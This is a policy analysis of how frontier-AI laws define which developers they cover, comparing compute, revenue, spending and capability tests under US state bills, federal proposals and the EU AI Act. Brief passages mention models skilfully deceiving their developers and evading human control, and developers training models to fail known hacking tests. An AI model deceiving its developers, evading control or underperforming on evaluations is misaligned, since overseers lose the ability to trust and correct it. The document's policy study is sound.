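Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this limit and admit that they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and rules for large companies might not be enough. They argue that such rules would still be necessary, because the strongest models would pose risks of their own, such as more skilled deception of their developers. A separate set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier built the dangerous models, but they doubt that this would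 last. They also think strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation.

The government tests of Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, suggest that this problem already partly exists for cyberattacks. The evidence that such models would help someone make a biological weapon is much weaker, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's worst case is still only a possibility.

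One recommendation is to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defense. A spending test could help because the largest spenders usually develop a dangerous ability before developers that spend less. If the leading companies had to report what their models could do, hospitals and utilities might get several months to prepare before a similar model was free to download. A heavily funded lab that keeps its models private could be the first to develop such an ability, and under the FRONTIER Act's double condition it would not have to report the results of any risk assessment.

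## Would a compute or capability test catch what revenue misses?

A compute test can cover a lab with no sales as soon as it starts a large training run. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would bring in several lean developers and many companies whose models pose little danger. A capability test could separate those two groups, but only after someone had trained a model and tested it well. The European Union combines the two kinds of test and ignores revenue.

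### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The process has four parts:

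1. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will.
2. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains. The Commission can reject the argument.
3. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.
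4. The Commission can change the threshold, and the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

The Commission weighs seven criteria when it designates a model, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. One criterion, high impact on the market, resembles the market reach that Appenzeller and Perault wanted revenue to measure. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 EU businesses have registered to use the model. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that passing the EU's compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary for coverage. In the American state laws, passing the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient for the heavier duties.

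Developers in this class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They pay for their own evaluations, though the Commission can also run tests. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab with no sales could be fined up to €15 million.

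The EU counts compute slightly more broadly than the states do, because its total includes generating synthetic training data. This adds little to the total for a distilled model. Generating the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1 would take about 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/25,000 of the EU threshold, assuming a model with 49 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter per token. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher model does not count.

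The Act also leaves out labs that keep their models private, because it applies to developers that put a model on the EU market and excludes models used only for research and development before release. A lab like Safe Superintelligence could train a model with more than 10^25 operations and probably have no obligations under the Act until it offered a product in Europe.

### Which models fall between 10^25 and 10^26?

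By the estimates given earlier, an American legislature that adopted the lower threshold would catch Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25 operations), Thinking Machines' Inkling (1.1 × 10^25) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.1 to 2.8 × 10^25 for pre-training), all of which fall below the higher one. OpenAI's GPT-5 also falls between the two thresholds, by a speculative estimate.

Reflection's Beam probably exceeded 10^25 operations too. Its pre-training used far fewer, but the four weeks of reinforcement learning that followed would have brought the total above that threshold if each chip averaged 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, about a tenth of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

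K3 is the best argument for the lower threshold. It has a high general score and some ability to attack networks, yet Moonshot would have no obligations under a 10^26 threshold if these estimates are right.

But the lower threshold would have missed most of the open-weight models that came before K3. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a borderline case. Its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so reinforcement learning that used another 4 percent would have pushed it over the threshold.

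A fixed compute threshold will misclassify more models each year. If efficiency improves 2.8 times a year, one of the rates estimated earlier, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.6 × 10^24 next year and fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips will also let more companies use over 10^25 operations to train models that are well behind the frontier. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of that size already costs only about $11 million.

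A legislature could also set different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The state laws cover only broadly trained, general-purpose models, so they exclude specialist biology models however much compute their developers used.

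### Covering copies of a stronger model

New York briefly had another way to cover lean developers. The original RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed this clause and the act's spending test, according to Maldonado.

The distillation clause would have covered fewer developers than it seems to. It applied only if the model being distilled was itself a frontier model, so a developer could have distilled an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations without triggering it. Even then, a developer would have owed the act's duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A company that spent $11 million distilling one model from Claude would have met the $5 million condition but not the $100 million one.

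Distillation is also only one way to derive a small model from a large one. Maldonado lists three others:

- Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits.
- Pruning deletes parameters that matter little.
- Sparse upcycling copies parts of an ordinary model to build a mixture-of-experts model, then trains it further.

A clause that names one technique invites developers to use another.

The final version of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning compute would have been easier to verify than distillation, but the threshold would have exempted nearly everyone who modifies open models, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

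### Anthropic's draft bill and the startup objection

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents proposals from the company's June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

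David Sacks, a venture capital investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the bill the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The article gives the bill's compute threshold as 10^25 operations, apparently based on his post.

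On November 30, Sacks said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large labs could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

He is right about how widely a 10^25 threshold would apply by itself, since most of the 29 neolabs could afford an $11 million run. His argument that the threshold would cover less capable systems is weaker, because K3 probably falls in this range and danger has not grown in proportion to compute, even across a hundredfold gap.

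Anthropic's June framework addresses his point. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework's rules apply only to developers of very large models that have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that spent $30 million would be exempt even if it passed 10^25 operations. This "compute AND (revenue OR spending)" design also improves on California's revenue test by counting only revenue from AI, so it would leave out a grocery chain that trained one model.

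However, the law firm describes these size conditions as part of the framework, not the draft bill. Sacks's objection would apply in full if the bill dropped them. If the bill kept them, his worry that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley would be hard to justify, since few startups spend $1 billion a year on research.

Safety advocates disliked the draft for different reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. A developer outside the federal coverage threshold would then no longer have even the lighter duties those state laws impose now.

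Anthropic soon promised revisions. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered four main criticisms, none of which concerned the compute threshold. They were about state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft reflected the summer's incidents. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

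### Defining coverage by capability

A capability test does not depend on how a developer built its model. Lawmakers have written two kinds. One compares a model with others, as the EU does, and the other lists dangerous abilities.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have covered a developer that matched that performance with less compute. The final version replaced this test with a $100 million cost condition that models had to meet in addition to the compute threshold, which narrowed the bill.

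The original clause would have compared new models with a 2024 model that nobody had built, because no model passed 10^26 training operations until Grok 3 in 2025. Still, Kimi K2.5 would probably have met the standard, because it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

Biden's order covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. That clause suits open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards. But the order's reporting duties relied on a temporary compute threshold of 10^26 operations, pending criteria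 from the Commerce Department.

A definition that compares models with the frontier can cover different models than one based on a list of abilities. Suppose a model can break into small companies' networks by itself, and six months later the best models can break into banks. The first model would drop out of coverage under the comparison, even though it was no less dangerous. It would stay covered under the list for as long as the ability remained a threat.

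In a proposal published by the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado calls on Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, with advice from companies and a process for regular updates. She also wants the definition to cover only a small number of models at the current frontier. These aims will conflict as more models gain a given dangerous ability, so a legislature that adopted her plan would have to decide which comes first. She does not specify who would test the models, when, or who would pay.

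The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a coverage test with no revenue condition in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The test would at first cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would later adopt a capability definition with CAISI's help.

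Government teams would do all the testing at first, with their own funding, and would examine models that a developer uses only internally. Accredited private verifiers would join once enough of them existed. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine every area of risk. In the third, two verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would always do some of the examinations itself so that its staff stayed competent.

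OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, 2026. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's first element as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If OpenAI means to copy the state laws' coverage rules as well as their duties, federal law would include the revenue test. Developers would then mostly test their own models at their own expense, with an audit like the one in Illinois if Congress copied that part too.

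President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in the same week. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the evaluations as reviews by federal agencies. Because the framework is voluntary, a lab that wants to stay private can decline to take part.

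ARI writes that the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Officials who decide case by case can act on a test result regardless of the developer's revenue, but the developer cannot predict whether its model will be blocked.

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Who tests | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's designation | The developer; the Commission can too | Before and after release | The developer, for its own tests |
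| Maldonado | CAISI's capability definition | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ARI | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training; capability later | Government, then also accredited verifiers | During development, internal use and release | Government at first |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary participation | Federal agencies | During early access | Presumably the agencies |
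| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 operations (24/7 Wall St.); size conditions unclear | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodically | Developers may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent this. Leniency matters more under a capability trigger, since the evaluator's finding would decide whether the developer owes the duties at all.

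### Would developers stop looking?

A trigger that depends on test results gives developers a reason not to test. Moonshot tested how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could find and exploit software flaws and published the score. If a high score brought heavier duties, testing would have exposed Moonshot to them, while a rival that ran no tests would have avoided them. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral failing grades for risk assessment, which suggests that some developers would readily skip this work.

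A law can assign the testing to someone other than the developer. CAISI and AISI assessed K3's cyber skills before Moonshot published the weights, and the result did not depend on what Moonshot chose to measure. This works only for models that outsiders can use. For a private model, the government needs a right of access, as ARI proposes, or the law needs a condition that does not depend on what the developer knows. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 had such a condition, based on what a developer could "reasonably" expect of its model.

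The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. If K3's true success rate on the simulated network attack is 10 percent, as its one success in ten attempts suggests, a tester who gave it three attempts would see no success 73 percent of the time (0.9^3) and might declare it safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as the model itself. Testing the model alone could therefore understate what a customer or an attacker can do with it.

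False alarms are also a problem. Suppose that 200 models have passed some compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about half the developers it brought in would be there by mistake. A second round of testing on the flagged models would remove most of these mistakes and would cost little compared with putting all 200 developers under the full duties.

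### Abilities that appear only after training

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts a run, but it cannot measure a model's abilities until training is at least well under way. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists this predictability as a main advantage of compute tests, along with the ease of verifying them.

The delay matters most for theft and internal use, because these dangers can begin before release. If a law required security measures only after a lab found a dangerous ability at the end of training, the measures would come late.

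On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Only something known in advance, such as planned compute or spending, can trigger a duty that applies before training.

Developers can shorten the delay by testing partly trained versions of a model during the training run. This would help a regulator only if the developer already had a duty to test.

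### Keeping the test current

Capability tests go out of date in different ways depending on what they measure. If a law covers models that score close to the best on a general benchmark, the test stops working once many models score near the maximum, because it can no longer rank them. A test for a dangerous ability still gives the regulator important information when every new model passes, because it shows that they all have the ability. It becomes obsolete when the world changes, for example when software companies have fixed the flaws that models must exploit to pass.

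Developers also train toward public tests. Inflated scores do little harm to casual readers of a benchmark, but a law that relies on tests of dangerous skills gives developers a reason to score low. After Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data, the model scored lower on the company's hacking test than a version trained with that material. An incentive to do this benefits the public if the lower score reflects a real loss of hacking skill, but a model trained only to fail one known test would remain as dangerous as before.

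Someone therefore has to update any capability test, and American law makes that difficult. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, so courts no longer have to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that redefined "frontier model" to include dozens of new companies could expect a lawsuit on both grounds. Maldonado would put CAISI in charge of the definition, but CAISI tests models and does not write binding rules, so Congress would need to explicitly give that power to it or another agency.

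The bills so far give regulators little freedom to adjust their compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its figures but not lower them, even though it tells them to take better algorithms into account. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The Energy Department would test each model before release. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

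Bullock called the rulemaking power in Anthropic's draft "almost nonexistent", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The ARI blueprint is more flexible because its regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it as it became a worse guide to capability.

A regulator that can adjust a threshold can be lobbied to raise it, and a startup cannot plan around a number that may change every year. The EU limits this risk by letting its Parliament or its member governments block the Commission's amendments.

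### Four developers under four laws

Four invented developers show how the tests work together:

- **The quiet lab** has no sales. It spent $0.8 billion on AI this year and $1.1 billion over the past three years, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has released nothing.
- **The lean lab** earned $40 million last year and has spent $0.3 billion over three years. It trained a strong model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it.
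- **The growing lab** earned $300 million last year and will earn $3 billion this year. It will spend $1.8 billion on AI this year, bringing its three-year total to $3 billion. Its largest run took 3 × 10^26 operations.
- **The conglomerate** is a foreign company with $40 billion in yearly sales. It spends $2 billion a year on AI and has published the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

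The table applies four coverage thresholds. The spending column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion last year or plans to this year.

| Developer | SB 53, large tier | FRONTIER Act, large tier | $1 billion spending test | EU 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lab | Exempt: no revenue | Exempt: enough spending, no revenue | Exempt: $0.8 billion | Above it, but owes nothing without an EU release |
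| Lean lab | Exempt: too little compute | Exempt: too little compute | Exempt: too little spending | Covered, unless it rebuts |
| Growing lab | Exempt until January 1 | Covered | Covered: plans $1.8 billion | Covered |
| Conglomerate | Exempt: too little compute | Exempt: too little compute | Covered | Covered, unless it rebuts |

California's large tier covers none of the four developers this year, while the other three tests cover the growing lab. The quiet lab escapes all four tests, although it has trained a model with twice the compute of the American threshold. Its revenue is too low for two of the tests, its spending is $0.2 billion short of the third, and its secrecy exempts it from the fourth. It would still have the lighter duties in California, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

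The EU's result for the conglomerate depends on how the Act treats open weights. The Act exempts many developers of free open-source models from some paperwork, but not developers of models with systemic risk. It also requires foreign developers of such models to appoint a representative in the EU, which American states do not require.

### Joining the tests with AND or OR

To count needless coverage, the comparison needs some developers that a law should leave out. Suppose that all four developers above have dangerous models and that two more companies do not:

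- **The retailer** has $50 billion in sales, has spent $0.3 billion on AI over three years, and trained a customer-service model with 2 × 10^25 operations.
- **The startup** has $10 million in sales, has spent $0.1 billion, and trained a translation model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

In the next table, "revenue" means more than $500 million last year and "spending" means at least $1 billion over three years, unless the row gives another figure. Each rule applies to a lab whether or not it has released a model.

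| Coverage rule | Dangerous developers covered (of 4) | Harmless companies covered (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 AND revenue (SB 53) | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 AND spending AND $50 million revenue over three years (FRONTIER Act) | 1: growing lab | 0 |
| 10^26 AND (revenue OR spending) | 2: quiet lab, growing lab | 0 |
| 10^26 AND $100 million a year on training (ARI) | 2: quiet lab, growing lab | 0 |
| 10^25 AND (revenue OR spending) | 3: all but the lean lab | 1: retailer |
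| 10^25 AND spending | 3: all but the lean lab | 0 |
| 10^25 alone | 4 | 2 |
| (10^26 OR capability) AND revenue | 1: conglomerate | 0 |
| 10^26 OR capability | 4 | 0, if the test makes no mistakes |

Requiring developers to meet either the revenue or the spending threshold, instead of both, brings in the quiet lab, the case critics of the revenue test care about most. ARI gets the same result with no revenue condition. Neither change affects the lean lab or the conglomerate, because both fall below 10^26 operations.

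Lowering the compute threshold brings in the conglomerate, but it also brings in the retailer if the size test is total revenue, which includes grocery sales. A spending test leaves the retailer out, and so would counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic's framework does. But that framework's $1 billion yearly spending condition would miss the quiet lab, which spent $0.8 billion.

A size condition can also undo a good capability test. Under "(10^26 OR capability) AND revenue", a regulator could prove that the lean lab's model was dangerous and still have no power over the lab. The growing lab would be exempt until January, and the quiet lab would be exempt for as long as it sold nothing.

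The last row looks best partly because it assumes a perfect test. With the error rates used earlier, the test would have a 10% chance of missing the lean lab and a 5% chance of wrongly covering each harmless company. The two labs above 10^26 would be covered whatever the test found, so its errors would affect only companies below that threshold.

These counts depend on invented figures, so they show how the rules behave, not how many real companies each rule would affect. For example, if the retailer spent $1 billion on AI for its warehouses, it would meet the spending test too. Real developers are also harder to sort into dangerous and harmless.

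Legislators could use the tests in sequence. A developer that passed 10^25 operations would have to notify the regulator and let it test the model. The full duties would apply only to developers that passed 10^26 operations or whose model showed a dangerous ability. The retailer and the startup would then have to give notice and submit to a test, which would cost them far less than a safety framework, regular reports and a yearly audit.

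ARI expects the number of tests, more than their difficulty, to strain the government as coverage grows. The sequence would add to that strain, since Epoch projects more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and even more will pass 10^25. Regulators could start with a short automated test and have experts test only the models that do well on it.

The order of these steps matters most for the conglomerate. If the regulator tested its model only after release, people would already have downloaded the weights, and the new duties could apply only to its next model. Requiring notice when training began would give the regulator a chance to test the model before release. Of these triggers, only training compute would let a developer know at that point that it had to give notice.
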